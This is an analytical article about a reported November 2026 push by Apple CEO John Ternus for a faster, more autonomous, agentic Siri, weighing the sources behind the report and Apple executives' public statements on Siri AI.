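# The November 2026 report that Apple's CEO pressed for a faster, more autonomous Siri

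## Siri, its delays and the people in charge

On 8 November 2026 Mark Gurman, who covers Apple for Bloomberg, reported that the company's new chief executive, John Ternus, was unhappy with Apple's pace on artificial intelligence. According to the report, Ternus had pressed the software chief, Craig Federighi, in a private meeting to move quickly towards a Siri that could complete tasks on its own. The report drew notice partly because of its timing. Prior (2026), in *Apple (NASDAQ: AAPL) CEO Ternus Privately Drives Siri Agent Push*, contrasted it with a call with analysts six days earlier, on which Ternus had spoken calmly of Siri, the iPhone's assistant, expanding over time.

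Apple has not confirmed any of this. The accounts below of Gurman's newsletter come from outlets that summarised it, including MacDailyNews' *Apple explores agentic AI for Siri so it can finish tasks* (2026) and Rechsteiner's German-language *Bericht: Ternus drängt Federighi zu mehr KI-Tempo* (2026).

Most voice assistants handle one request and then wait for the next. If you ask one whether a shop has paid your refund, it looks through your email, tells you no and stops, and you have to remember to ask again next week. An agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, works out the steps and carries them out with little supervision. If you gave an agent the goal of getting your refund, it might check the inbox every few days, notice that the promised date had passed, write to the shop, and come back to you when the money arrived or when it got stuck. MacDailyNews also uses a refund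 as its example, though it mentions only tracking the refund's status and handling the work over time. It calls this a standing task, meaning a job the assistant keeps pursuing without a new command for every step.

An assistant can carry out many steps, such as five actions across three apps, and still fall short of this kind of agent if it does them all in response to one command and then stops. The Siri that Apple released in autumn 2026 works roughly this way.

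Five executives appear repeatedly in the story. Ternus, a mechanical engineer by training, ran Apple's hardware engineering before he became chief executive on 1 September 2026. His predecessor, Tim Cook, had held the job since 2011 and is now executive chairman. Federighi is senior vice president of software engineering and has overseen most of Apple's AI work since late 2025. John Giannandrea, who joined Apple in 2018, was head of AI until December 2025. Mike Rockwell led the development of the Vision Pro headset, took over Siri in early 2025, and is now reportedly thinking of leaving.

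### Promised in 2024, released in 2026

On 10 June Apple (2024) introduced Apple Intelligence, a set of generative AI features for the iPhone, iPad and Mac. The announcement said Siri would be able to use personal information stored on the phone, so that someone could ask "When is Mom's flight landing?" and Siri would find the flight details and check them against live tracking. Siri would also be able to use what was on the screen. If a friend texted a new address, the user could tell Siri to add it to the friend's contact card. Siri would also carry out tasks inside apps, including other companies' apps, such as sending photos from Saturday's barbecue to a named friend.

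Even then, Apple described these features as still to come. Apple Intelligence was to arrive as a beta that autumn, with some features following "over the course of the next year", which would naturally be read as some time in 2025. Each of the examples is a single request with a single answer or action, so delivering everything on time would have given Apple a much better assistant, but not an agent.

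Apple postponed the Siri overhaul in 2025. At its developer conference that June, it admitted that the new version was not ready, as Fortune's *Apple admits it's not ready to roll out Siri AI* (2025) reported. In December, Cook promised "a more personalized Siri" for the following year. The Next Web's *Apple is betting John Ternus will bring back Jobs-era decisiveness* reports three delays since 2024.

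In the meantime Apple had sought outside help. On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement on Google's blog (Google, 2026). Google's Gemini models and cloud technology would become the basis for the next generation of Apple Foundation Models, the general-purpose models on which Apple builds its AI features. Those features would include the personalised Siri "coming this year". The companies did not disclose terms. According to *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026), Bloomberg's reporters had learned in late 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

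Sullivan (2026) explains in *Inside the new Siri AI and the privacy paradox of Apple Intelligence* that Apple's top cloud model is its own, refined from Gemini and fitted to Apple's hardware. The common shorthand "Siri now runs on Gemini" is therefore slightly inaccurate. Sullivan cites a Bloomberg report that the starting point was a specialised Gemini model with about 1.2 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. According to the joint statement, Apple Intelligence continues to run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, the company's system for processing harder requests on servers without keeping the user's data.

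People inside Apple disagree about why the company needed someone else's model. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Strategy Firms Up Under Craig Federighi* (2026), summarising a report in The Information, says Federighi had concluded that Apple's own models did not perform well enough on its devices. Members of the team that built them thought they were being blamed for poor optimisation, which was the software organisation's job. Some also complained that nobody had told them clearly what their models were for. Apple plans to keep developing its own models, and it reportedly hopes to shrink the ones it derives from partners so that more of the work can run on the phone. The Gemini deal may therefore be temporary, although it runs for several years.

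On 8 June, Apple (2026) finally showed the result, under the name Siri AI. Rockwell presented it, and Fortune (2026) described it as delivering the improvements promised in 2024. Sullivan recounts the keynote demonstration, in which a presenter asked Siri to plan a watch party for a World Cup match. Siri fetched the fixture list from the web, found a mention of coconut cookies in the user's old messages, drafted an invitation that included the recipe, and prepared it to send to a group chat.

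Developers could test Siri AI that day. Everyone else got it with iOS 27, that autumn's iPhone software. Apple had said in June that Siri AI would reach users as a beta, in English first, on the iPhone 15 Pro and later models. It would not be available at first on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, or on any device in China while Apple worked through the regulatory requirements there. Apple had added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish by 27 October, according to a MacDailyNews headline. It was still rolling out the assistant when Gurman reported, less than two weeks later, that Ternus wanted to move beyond it.

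At a session for journalists after the June keynote, Rockwell explained why the new Siri took so long. 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* quotes him at length. He said that his team already had a new Siri working in 2025. It was "sort of incremental on top of the original Siri", with added tool calling, which let the model use other software to fetch information or do something. The team also had a second design that needed far more extensive changes. They felt the first version didn't deliver the experience they wanted, so they chose the second and rebuilt Siri from the ground up on the new models.

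TechRadar's *'We tore it to the ground'* partly doubted Rockwell's account, suggesting that a company with Apple's talent might have known earlier what a real AI assistant would take, with so many rival models to study. That seems fair. Rockwell was also describing 2025, the year he took over, so his account does not cover the months after June 2024, when Apple had announced the features and could not finish them. His account makes the delay sound like a choice between two designs, but the new models he gave much of the credit to rely on a Gemini agreement that Apple announced only in January 2026, so part of the wait was probably for a model good enough to build on. None of this contradicts what he said about the discarded version, but it suggests that the discarded version explains only part of the delay.

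### How Federighi came to run AI

Federighi was an unlikely choice for the job. According to MacRumors' summary of The Information's report, he regarded AI as unpredictable and hard to control, and preferred software whose behaviour designers could specify in advance. He rejected proposals to have AI rearrange the iPhone's home screen, saying the changes would confuse people. Colleagues described him as very careful with money and wary of investments with uncertain returns, while OpenAI, Meta and Google were spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres, chips and researchers. Rockwell was rebuked after he proposed an AI-driven interface in about 2019 and criticised Federighi's approach as too conservative.

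ChatGPT at least partly changed Federighi's mind. After its release in late 2022, he experimented with large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, became convinced of their potential, and told his teams to look for ways to put similar abilities into Apple's products.

He was not yet in charge of AI, though. That began to change at a meeting of senior executives in early 2025. Gurman reconstructed the meeting in June 2026, and 9to5Mac's *New report details Apple's AI shakeup* summarises his account. Apple Intelligence had flopped, and the Siri overhaul was about to slip. Cook was not there, and the executives had to agree on what to recommend to him. Jeff Williams, then chief operating officer, opened the meeting, and Federighi did most of the talking. Rockwell volunteered to fix Siri, and AppleInsider notes that the launch of the Vision Pro had given him the standing to offer.

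Rockwell believed he would replace Giannandrea as head of AI. Federighi, who had rebuked Rockwell about six years earlier, argued that Rockwell should take over only Siri and report to him as part of the software team. By March 2025, Cook was close to approving the plan. Siri then moved from Giannandrea's group to the software division, where Rockwell ran it under Federighi.

That autumn Federighi told a joint meeting of the software and AI teams, along with some warmer remarks, that he was dissatisfied with Apple's progress in AI. A year later, if Gurman is right, Federighi received much the same complaint himself.

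Apple (2025) announced on 1 December that Giannandrea was stepping down, would stay on as an adviser, and would retire in the spring of 2026. Accounts of his exit differ. 9to5Mac, retelling Gurman's story of the early 2025 meeting, refers to Giannandrea's "eventual ouster", while Bloomberg's *Apple AI Head John Giannandrea to Leave After Chaotic Stint* (2025), published on the day of the announcement, describes him as "stepping down" after a tumultuous tenure. The safest description is Apple's, that he stepped down. There is still good reason to think he left from a weak position, because he had lost control of Siri months earlier and AppleInsider reports that Cook had little confidence in him by the time of the executives' meeting.

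The same statement said that Amar Subramanya had joined as vice president of AI, reporting to Federighi and in charge of foundation models, machine-learning research, and AI safety and evaluation. Subramanya had spent 16 years at Google, where he was head of engineering for the Gemini assistant, and then worked for Microsoft. Apple hired him six weeks before it announced the Gemini deal. The rest of Giannandrea's organisation went to Sabih Khan and Eddy Cue, so Federighi does not run all of Apple's AI, as is often reported. He does run Siri and the models behind it, which are the parts that matter most for an agent, and there is no longer a separate head of AI to share the blame if Siri is late again.

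### From Cook to Ternus

Apple announced in April 2026 that it would change chief executives on 1 September. The board approved the change unanimously, and Cook stayed through the summer to work on the handover. As executive chairman, he helps with parts of the business, including dealings with policymakers around the world.

Ternus joined Apple's product design team in 2001, became a vice president of hardware engineering in 2013 and joined the executive team in 2021. The announcement credits him with work on the iPad, AirPods, many generations of the iPhone, and the Mac. It covers durability, recycled aluminium and 3D-printed titanium at length, but lists no software or AI project among his achievements. According to The Next Web's summary, Bloomberg presented his appointment as a bet on "Jobs-era decisiveness", with decisions concentrated at the top and faster progress on AI, where Apple's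 models trailed competing models that were already a year old.

Gurman's earlier reporting suggests that Cook, like the new chief executive in the November report, was demanding about AI. After Apple Intelligence flopped, according to PhoneArena's *Tim Cook has months left as Apple's CEO*, Cook became more closely involved in AI than in any product initiative for a decade, and he pushed Federighi and other executives to do better because he thought they had badly underperformed. Apfelpatient adds that he made more of the decisions himself than he usually did, and gave the workforce a kind of address on AI. These articles all retell Gurman's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. Gurman is also the source for the private meeting with Ternus, and there seems to be little reason to believe that account but not the one about Cook.

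On that evidence, two successive chief executives have put pressure on Federighi over AI. Cook needed him to rescue features that Apple had already advertised. Ternus, who took over as those features were about to reach customers, is reportedly asking for a kind of Siri that Apple has never publicly promised.

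## What the Bloomberg report said

Gurman published the story in Power On, his Sunday newsletter. Rechsteiner lists four items from that issue: Ternus's meeting with Federighi, plans for a more agentic Siri, a new development rhythm for iOS 28, and the possibility that Rockwell will step back. One-sentence retellings tend to combine the first two, so that Ternus calls Federighi in and tells him to turn Siri into an agent. *Apple CEO reportedly wants an agentic Siri, and he wants it fast* (Chawake, 2026) does this in its headline. Rechsteiner lists the meeting and the agent plans separately, and the evidence for each is different, though the combined version may well be close to what happened.

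### The closed-door meeting

Ternus held the meeting in the weeks before the newsletter came out, according to *El CEO de Apple exigiría al jefe de software una estrategia* (Montoro, 2026). He told Federighi that Apple had to speed up its software roadmap, the internal plan of what it will build and when. He also wanted Apple to move quickly beyond making only the improvements that Siri needed. Rechsteiner attributes this to Ternus's frustration that Apple, in his view, did not treat AI as urgently as its competitors did.

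One word in the report, "accelerate", looks like a quotation. Writers in German, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese, including Schock (2026) in *Apple*, all put their own word for it in quotation marks, so the English they worked from probably had the marks too. Even then, Gurman got the word through somebody else. The line about Siri is less certain. すまほん!!'s *ターナスCEO、Appleの遅れたAI開発の「加速」を要求。SiriがAIエージェントに進化へ！* (2026) puts it in quotation marks, but is translating an account by the technology site Gizmodo into Japanese, so it is hard to tell whose words they are.

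The paraphrases differ enough to change the story slightly. In TecStudio's *Ternus cobra de Federighi aceleração no software após reunião a portas fechadas* (2026), Ternus orders an end to merely incremental improvements. Montoro writes that he wants to go beyond the basic improvements Siri has already received, which sounds more like a judgment of the version Apple released in September. Levytam (2026), in *Ternus Reportedly Urges Federighi to Accelerate Apple's AI Plans*, describes a "more ambitious" roadmap, which can conflict with a faster one because bigger features usually take longer.

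It is also unclear what Ternus wants to speed up. MacTechNews' *John Ternus drängt Craig Federighi zu schnellerer Software-Enwicklung und Kurskorrekturen* suggests he may want either quicker planning, which would give engineers more time for the actual work, or more frequent releases. The site found the demand for speed surprising at first because many users already complain about bugs.

MacTechNews also describes several meetings, while the other accounts describe one. All these writers worked from the same newsletter or from English summaries of it, so the plural is probably a misreading. The accounts also differ on whom Ternus was frustrated with, which is harder to settle. Rechsteiner and Spider's Web's *Nowy szef Apple'a ma dość żółwiego tempa* (2026) report that he was frustrated with the company. TecStudio, which drew on 9to5Mac, reports that he was frustrated with Federighi's own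 reluctance to embrace AI, and MacTechNews reports something similar. Federighi is in charge of both Siri and the models behind it, so the two complaints overlap a good deal, but the second is much more personal.

The accounts differ on whether Ternus asked for an agent, and none shows that he used the word. Montoro writes that he is demanding a strategy that would make Siri an agent, and Gizchina's *Apple Plans Agent Siri for 2027, China Waits* (2026) says he is pushing Federighi "on the point". In Rechsteiner's version, Ternus asks for speed and for more than obligatory repairs to Siri, and the agent belongs to a separate item. It is reasonable to infer from those requests that he wants an agent. If iOS 27 supplied most of the improvements that Siri needed, an agent is the obvious next thing to build, and the rivals whose urgency Ternus reportedly envies already sell agents.

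### "As early as next year"

Some of Gurman's original English wording about the agent is available because すまほん!! embeds his X post from the same day. He wrote that Apple "eyes autonomous, agentic Siri as early as next year" and named Grok, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots as the products it would compete with. The goal was an assistant that could "proactively manage tasks and get things done on your behalf". The headline verb "eyes" commits Apple to very little, and "explores", used in the newsletter's web address, is no stronger. MacDailyNews also calls the plans exploratory.

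The newsletter's claim about 2027 seems to combine what Gurman heard from sources about Apple's direction with his own estimate of the date. *애플 시리, 이르면 내년 스스로 목표 쫓는 AI 에이전트로 변신…CEO가 ‘가속’ 압박* (송, 2026), a Korean digest of the English coverage, translates the passage as saying that Gurman had heard Apple ultimately wants to move in the direction of these rival products, and that he thinks it could make Siri more like an agent as early as next year. すまほん!! divides the claim in the same way.

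Other writers merge the two. MacRumors' *Siri AI Rumored to Become 'More Like an Agent'* (2026) reports Gurman as saying he "was told" that Apple could do it next year, and Gizchina attributes the date directly to his sources. The version that separates the two is more likely to be right, because a summary can easily merge two clauses, while a Korean and a Japanese writer are unlikely to split a single clause in the same way. Gurman's post is too short to include the distinction, so it doesn't settle the question.

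So 2027 is best read as a forecast by a well-informed outsider. Apple may have an internal deadline, but these accounts don't establish one.

According to both 송 and すまほん!!, Gurman based his forecast on the argument that consumers and the market leave Apple few other options. That is a sensible point about Apple's incentives, but it isn't evidence of how far Apple's engineers have got. Apple also had every reason to ship the 2024 version of Siri on time, and it was still late.

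The forecast came with two large qualifications. MacRumors wrote that nobody yet knows what form the plan will take if it goes ahead. Rechsteiner (2026), in *Siri soll 2027 zum Agenten werden*, goes further and reports that Apple may drop the plan. He seems to credit both cautions to Gurman, whereas 송 credits the one about the plan's form to MacRumors. Both are good cautions, and they were among the first details lost as the story spread.

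### What later articles added

Within two days, Spider's Web told Polish readers that further changes to Siri would arrive in the next year because of Ternus's pressure. By 23 November, Chawake (2026), in *Apple’s AI agent may arrive too late as rivals race ahead*, described an Apple agent as "in the works" and worried that Apple's slow release cycle would leave Siri behind. The worry is reasonable, but the article presented an idea that Apple was exploring as a product under development, with no sign of any new reporting in between.

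MacDailyNews put agentic Siri "in iOS 28" in its headline, but its article says only that the shift could begin as early as next year and that Apple has confirmed no timeline or features. 송 writes that Gurman named iOS 28 as the next big software milestone, which doesn't confirm that the agent will be part of it. The newsletter discussed both, which may explain why they were linked. iOS 28 should also arrive in 2027. Because Apple normally previews such releases in June, Gizchina suggests a possible unveiling at the 2027 developer conference, but says no date is confirmed.

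Gizchina adds a claim that China will wait longer for an agent because the basic functions of the Chinese version of Siri must be finished first. This claim comes from a source on Weibo, the Chinese social network, not from Gurman. It is consistent with the regulatory delays Apple has acknowledged in China. The refund example is also an addition, and MacDailyNews does not attribute it to Gurman or anyone at Apple.

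Some additions are mistakes. TecStudio says Ternus had barely completed a year as chief executive, when he had been in the job for ten weeks, and it dates the Sunday newsletter to a Saturday. Montoro calls Giannandrea's departure a dismissal, which Apple never did. These errors don't affect the main story much, but they are a reason not to rely on a detail that appears in only one of these articles.

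### The portrait of Federighi

According to Rechsteiner's retelling, Gurman describes Federighi as an AI sceptic who worries about privacy and security, and about what AI will do to society and people's jobs. The privacy and security concerns are unsurprising in someone responsible for the software on people's phones, and Federighi has also insisted on privacy in public. Concern about society and jobs is more unusual for a software chief, and would be harder to address, since no change to Siri's design could do much about the labour market.

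He reportedly plans 12 to 18 months ahead, while Apple's hardware divisions plan several years ahead. Apple releases a new version of iOS every year, so his plans cover the next release and perhaps half of the one after. That works well enough for features that fit within a yearly cycle, but the rebuilt Siri was released more than two years after Apple first demonstrated it in June 2024. An agent that pursues goals for weeks, keeps track of what it has done and works across other companies' apps would probably not fit within a yearly cycle either. MacTechNews speculates that short planning also explains why Apple's updates often feel rushed.

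Ternus spent his career in hardware, which Apple plans years ahead. 凤凰网's *古尔曼：苹果高层一场秘密会议后，重塑AI、Siri战略就此发生大转弯* (2026), a Chinese summary of an earlier Gurman story, describes a previous attempt to plan Siri the same way. About ten years ago Dan Riccio, a former head of hardware at Apple, argued that the company needed a leader dedicated to AI, and asked Rockwell to draw up a five-year plan for rebuilding Siri, as if it were a chip or a headset. The top executives did not take it up. The summary doesn't say what Federighi thought of the plan, so he shouldn't be blamed for its failure.

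The portrait ends by describing how Federighi argues. He goes deep into technical detail and often keeps debating until the other side gives up, which makes it hard to disagree with him. TecStudio's version is harsher. It says he disputes proposals point by point and uses his technical knowledge to bury ideas that aren't his. It also says employees who spoke to Gurman reported that the software and design teams feel they have "limited influence" over the products. 송 relays a milder complaint from some staff that competing ideas have difficulty gaining support.

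Another newsroom's reporting supports part of this account. The Information's report of January 2026, which MacRumors summarised at the time, also portrayed Federighi as wary of AI and reluctant to spend money, and MacTechNews cites an older report that he personally checked what departments spent on snacks. In explaining his wariness of AI, The Information's sources stressed that it was unpredictable and expensive, while Gurman's stress its effects on users and society. Federighi could hold all of these views, or colleagues who know he is reluctant could be guessing at why.

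People who have lost arguments with Federighi are the most likely to say he wears others down. Rockwell is one of them, at least by a second-hand account. According to the Chinese summary of Gurman's June story, he at one point thought Federighi had not grasped how important AI was, and considered leaving the Siri project over it. A colleague who had won the same arguments, or who thought the rejected ideas were bad, might call the same habit thoroughness.

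The portrait of Federighi as a sceptic also leaves out a fair amount. 9to5Mac's *Apple exec says Siri will get ‘much bigger upgrade than we envisioned’* reported that, after taking over Siri, he told an all-hands meeting it would get a "much bigger upgrade than we envisioned". 송 passes on the view that he delivered a working Siri AI in a relatively short time. TecStudio credits Rockwell for that, but Rockwell ran the team and Federighi ran the division, so both can claim some. Federighi also approved rebuilding Siri on another company's models, which would be odd for a sceptic. Calling him cautious about what AI may do unsupervised would fit the known facts better, and would also explain a quarrel about agents.

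Gurman did not report that Federighi is leaving. According to MacTechNews, Apple has no plans to change its software leadership, and Ternus hopes to persuade Federighi to correct course. Schock wrote on the day of the report that Apple had not commented. None of the accounts cited here includes a reply from Federighi.

### What unnamed sources can establish

Gizchina advises readers to treat the story with care because it rests on unnamed sources and a single newsletter. The dozen or so articles that repeat it rely on that same newsletter. Comparing them shows fairly well what Gurman wrote, but they would also repeat any errors from his sources.

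An unnamed source can tell a reporter something true that no one would say openly, such as that a chief executive criticised a deputy. But readers don't know who the source is or how that person could know, although the reporter does. That matters a good deal for this meeting, because people outside the room could only have heard about it, directly or indirectly, from someone who was in it. Each retelling would preserve the gist (Ternus wants things to go faster) better than the wording or the tone. This makes the word "frustrated" less reliable than the gist, because it describes a state of mind. A firm but friendly request can easily turn into frustration by the time a third person describes it.

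Sources also choose what to tell. A source who wants Apple to move faster on AI gains from a story in which the new chief executive agrees. The story may still be true, and reporters allow for such motives, but this motive may explain why the accounts contain so much about Federighi's stubbornness and so little about what he answered. Apple's silence doesn't show whether the story is true, since a large company has little to gain from commenting on its executives' private conversations.

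Readers can check Gurman's earlier reports on Siri, and those about personnel changes were right. In March 2025 he reported that Rockwell would take over the Siri team and that Giannandrea would stay for the time being to oversee AI research, according to MacRumors' *Vision Pro Creator Taking Over Siri After Apple Intelligence Setbacks* (2025). Apple told its staff about the change the same day, according to Fortune's *Why Apple made changes to Siri leadership* (2025). Giannandrea stayed until the end of that year. Gurman also wrote that Cook had "lost confidence" in Giannandrea's ability to develop products. Apple has never said so, and although events fit that claim, they would also fit a milder account.

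Bloomberg's reporting on the product has held up too. It reported that Federighi had promised a much bigger upgrade at an internal meeting, and in June 2026 Apple (2026) announced "an entirely new version of Siri". The joint announcement in January confirmed the Google deal that Bloomberg had reported, but not the price. Earlier in 2026, according to 9to5Mac's summary, Bloomberg judged it "unlikely" that Rockwell would leave before delivering the new Siri, and he was still at Apple to deliver it.

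This is a good record, but the sample is small and leans towards stories that other outlets repeated, so it would miss errors that have been forgotten. The successes also concern decisions that Apple had taken or was about to take, and none was a forecast of a release date more than a year away. Siri's most frequent problem has been missed dates. In June 2024, a reporter with full access to Apple's plans would have wrongly predicted the personalised Siri for 2025, because Apple itself expected to release it then. Gurman's 2027 date could prove wrong in the same way, even if everything his sources told him is true.

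Rechsteiner writes in the newsletter that Siri's new abilities inside Apple's own apps, already in testing in iOS 27.3, could reach all users in December 2026, and that support for other companies' apps should follow as a preview in the spring. If Apple misses those dates, an agent in 2027 will look less likely, because the agent would need the same connections to apps.

### Has Apple's strategy changed at all?

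AppleInsider questions the story's framing more than its details. The summary of its article *Apple leadership allegedly has differing views on AI strategy* (2026) says the company "has seemingly held to the same strategy" that Giannandrea set nearly a decade ago. If so, reports of battles over strategy are a little puzzling.

This view has some merit. The Siri that Apple released in 2026 does much the same things as the one it promised in 2024, and Apple still divides the work between its devices and Private Cloud Compute. The company replaced its head of AI, its head of Siri and finally its chief executive, but it did not announce a different purpose for the assistant.

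But much else did change. 9to5Mac's *Here's how Apple's internal AI pivot happened, per Bloomberg* calls the partnership with Google "a major shift from Apple's original AI plans", which had relied on in-house technology. Taking the core of its assistant from a competitor is a large concession for a company that prefers to own its most important technology.

AppleInsider is therefore right about Apple's aim but mostly wrong about the means. Apple has wanted the same kind of assistant for years, but it has changed its mind about who should build the models and who should run the work. This makes the November report easier to believe, because Ternus could demand a faster roadmap, as he reportedly did, without rejecting the strategy. Apple has so far built Siri to wait for a request, so an agent that keeps working after the conversation ends would be the first real change in the aim since 2024.

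## What Apple's executives have said in public

Apple's executives spoke about Siri on the record several times between June and early November 2026. They sounded content with it, especially Ternus in the days just before Gurman reported his frustration. They also spoke more specifically about privacy, Siri's purpose and, eventually, agents.

### June to October

At the June developer conference, where Apple introduced Siri AI, software chief Federighi called privacy "non-negotiable". That leaves open most of what Siri may do, because Apple's usual promise is about who can see a person's data. Ternus repeated that promise on a November call, telling analysts that nobody, including Apple, could get at users' data through Siri AI, according to Eastmoney's *苹果财报会实录* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call. Apple could let an agent read every message on a phone without breaking the promise,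 as long as nobody else could see the messages. Federighi could therefore approve an agent without taking back what he said in June.

Cook held his ninetieth and last earnings call on 30 July, and *One last time, this is Tim* (Snell, 2026) provides the transcript. Ternus, the incoming chief executive, gave prepared remarks. Cook called running some AI requests on the device "very strategic, sort of a competitive weapon" (Fortune, 2026). When a phone handles a request itself, Apple saves the cost of handling it on a server, and the user's data stays on the phone.

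Ternus gave his first major interview as chief executive in September, to Mouloud Achour, host of *Clique* on the French channel Canal+. *Apple CEO John Ternus Says Siri AI Is ‘Not Designed to Be* (Blake, 2026) reports that the conversation turned to people who treat AI as a friend, a therapist or a romantic partner. "Siri AI is not designed to be your friend," Ternus said. He said it was meant to be an assistant and would "kind of resist any attempts to create a relationship". He added that people learn, grow and find happiness through other people, and that Apple did not want to replace that.

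This remark rules out an AI companion but leaves plenty of room for an agent. People expect a human assistant to keep chasing a refund without being reminded every week. The remark is also the easiest of Ternus's public claims to check, since anyone with a recent enough iPhone can try to befriend Siri and see how it responds.

In the same interview, on a French talk show, Achour asked Ternus whether someone with last year's iPhone needed to upgrade. The new models had gone on sale a few days earlier. By Blake's account, Ternus basically said no, even though that answer could cost Apple money.

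In October, John Ternus argued that Siri doesn't have to be the most intelligent assistant because its biggest advantage lies elsewhere, according to the summary in Tom's Guide's *Apple says Siri doesn't need to beat ChatGPT* (16 October). The article probably drew on the interview in TIME's *John Ternus Is Engineering a New Era for Apple* (2026), published the day before. The comparison with ChatGPT may be the website's own, so it would be unfair to attribute it to Ternus.

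He probably had in mind what the iPhone knows about its owner. On the November call he described the phone as an intelligent personal hub that is always with its owner and understands the owner's situation, from messages and photos to notes and apps. This advantage matters a great deal to an agent seeking a refund, though little to a chatbot answering a question about the French Revolution. The agent first has to find the order, the receipt and the shop's last email, and access to those may help it more than a cleverer model would. The October argument is therefore at least as good a reason for Apple to build an agent as it is to relax about AI.

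On 20 October, TIME released a video of its interview with Ternus that included more about design. According to Charlton's *Apple CEO John Ternus Explains What Makes Good Product Design* (2026), Ternus said in the video that improving the user's experience guides Apple's design decisions. AppleInsider's *Apple CEO John Ternus says design still means everything & includes whimsey* (2026) reports that he called respect for the user and beneficial products "job one". Almost any Apple executive of the past 25 years could have made these remarks, and they are weak evidence of how fast he wants Siri to change.

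### The Wired profile

Steven Levy interviewed Ternus for Wired for about half an hour in the last week of October, after Apple showed new MacBook Pros at an event in Los Angeles. *Apple's New CEO Isn't Worried About Siri Falling Behind on AI* (Blake, 2026) gives the fullest account of what Ternus said about AI. He accepted neither of the views critics tend to hold, that Apple is hopelessly behind with Siri or that it is cleverly avoiding the enormous cost of building the most advanced models. "Everyone has an opinion," he said. "I really like where we're at."

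He went on to say that Apple did not want to "ship AI for AI's sake". If it does the work properly, people won't have to think about whether AI or more traditional software did something for them, and will care only whether they love the result. (Apple had by then put "AI" in the assistant's name.)

"I really like where we're at" is the public statement that is hardest to reconcile with Gurman's report, a week later, that Ternus was frustrated with Apple's pace. But the headline of Blake's article, that he "isn't worried", goes further than what he said. Ternus could like Apple's position and still think the company was moving too slowly. He had good reasons to like it, since Apple had record iPhone sales, a working Siri at last, and no need to spend as much as OpenAI or Meta on data centres.

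The profile also presents Ternus as a choice for continuity. Johny Srouji, who has long led Apple's chip design, told Levy that the company's culture was "not going to change" and that nobody should expect Ternus to change everything. Greg Joswiak, the marketing chief, praised Ternus's instinct for products. Neither was talking about software schedules, and colleagues speaking on the record about a new boss rarely predict upheaval, so their comments are weak evidence against Gurman's account.

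Ternus met Federighi, his software chief, in the weeks before 8 November, but it is unclear whether this was before or after he spoke to Levy. If the meeting came first, Ternus had already told Federighi to speed up when he told the journalist he liked where Apple was. If it came afterwards, he may have changed his mind about the company's pace, although he would have had only a few days to do so.

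### The earnings call of 2 November

This was Ternus's first earnings call as chief executive. On these calls, executives present the quarter's results and take questions from financial analysts. Apple (2026) reported revenue of $114.5 billion for the quarter that ended on 26 September, up 12 percent from a year earlier, and earnings of $2.10 a share, up 14 percent. It also reported record revenue of $479 billion for the fiscal year.

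Ternus featured Siri AI prominently in his prepared opening remarks. He called it a new chapter, "powerful, personal, and private", and said Apple was very pleased with the reviews, according to MacDailyNews's live notes (2026). In Eastmoney's translation, he also said this was the Siri Apple had always wanted. The translation is abridged and partly machine-made, so his English wording may have differed slightly. *Apple’s new CEO sees early wins, but the honeymoon is over* (Herrera, 2026), published in Fortune, described the reviews as mixed. It said some analysts liked the new features, but overall the assistant lagged well behind the leading chatbots and the new personal agents from Meta and others.

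When asked about the industry's shift towards consumer agents, such as Meta's Muse, Ternus said Siri was "primarily request-based today". He added that its "orchestrator-driven architecture" would let Apple substantially expand what Siri can do over time. The orchestrator decides which model, app or data source handles each part of a request. Ternus called agentic abilities "promising tools for users", but stressed security and privacy and said people must be fully aware of what access they are granting.

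Most of this is what one would expect from a chief executive asked about a competitor's popular product, since he could hardly have told investors that agents were a fad or that Apple's architecture couldn't support them. The phrase "primarily request-based today" is more informative because he was conceding that Siri lacks something its rivals have, and executives have little reason to invent such concessions. The word "today" also suggests that he expects this to change, though he gave no date.

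His caution about access concerns the risk that an agent with legitimate access does something its owner never wanted. This is separate from the privacy Federighi spoke of in June, and keeping the data on the phone doesn't prevent it. Apple can promise that nobody else will see your messages, but it can't promise in the same way that you understood what you were agreeing to when you let an assistant read them, write to a shop in your name and perhaps spend your money.

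The published accounts differ on whether Ternus was setting a condition. In Herrera's version, Ternus gives a warning and doesn't say when agents might come. The summary of AppleInsider's *Siri AI will not get real chatbots until Apple can secure them* (2026) is firmer, stating that Apple wants to offer agentic tools in Siri AI, but not until it can be sure that users truly understand the risks. Eastmoney goes further in its own summary, writing that Apple will improve Siri step by step and won't aggressively open it up to uncontrolled autonomous agents. That wording is Eastmoney's, not Ternus's, and it sounds more like a policy than anything Herrera quotes.

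AppleInsider's headline and summary also give different conditions. The headline is about Apple making the technology secure, which engineers can test. The summary is about users understanding the risks, which is much harder to establish because many people approve permission requests without reading them. If Ternus meant the second condition literally, Apple could delay an agent for as long as it liked. He more likely meant that Apple would explain the access clearly and ask for consent, which it could do within a normal release schedule.

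Ternus and Kevan Parekh, the chief financial officer, said little about the roadmap for Siri AI but more about its costs. In *He admit it!*, Snell (2026) reports Parekh's explanation that the cloud costs of Siri AI would count as a cost of Apple's services business. Apple will also treat part of the price of each device as payment for Siri AI and record it as revenue gradually over the device's life. Both changes affect the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of what Apple sells. The margin was 47.9 percent, helped by tariff refunds, and Apple expects it to fall to between 45 and 46 percent in the December quarter. Snell attributes the drop to memory prices, while Herrera adds the cost of expanding Siri AI. Apple will also limit daily use of its cloud-based AI features, with a higher limit for subscribers to iCloud+, its paid storage and services plan.

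These arrangements suit an assistant that waits for requests. Siri handles more than 2.5 billion requests a day, according to AppleInsider's *Over 2.5 billion daily Siri requests put Apple's AI overhaul in perspective* (2026). Apple has a little over 2.5 billion active devices, so that is roughly one request per device per day. If each device also ran three standing tasks that needed a check every morning, the average would rise to about four. This is only a rough illustration, because some of those checks could run on the phone and plenty of people would never set up a standing task. But a chief executive who promised an agent on this call would probably have faced an immediate question about margins, which already worried investors.

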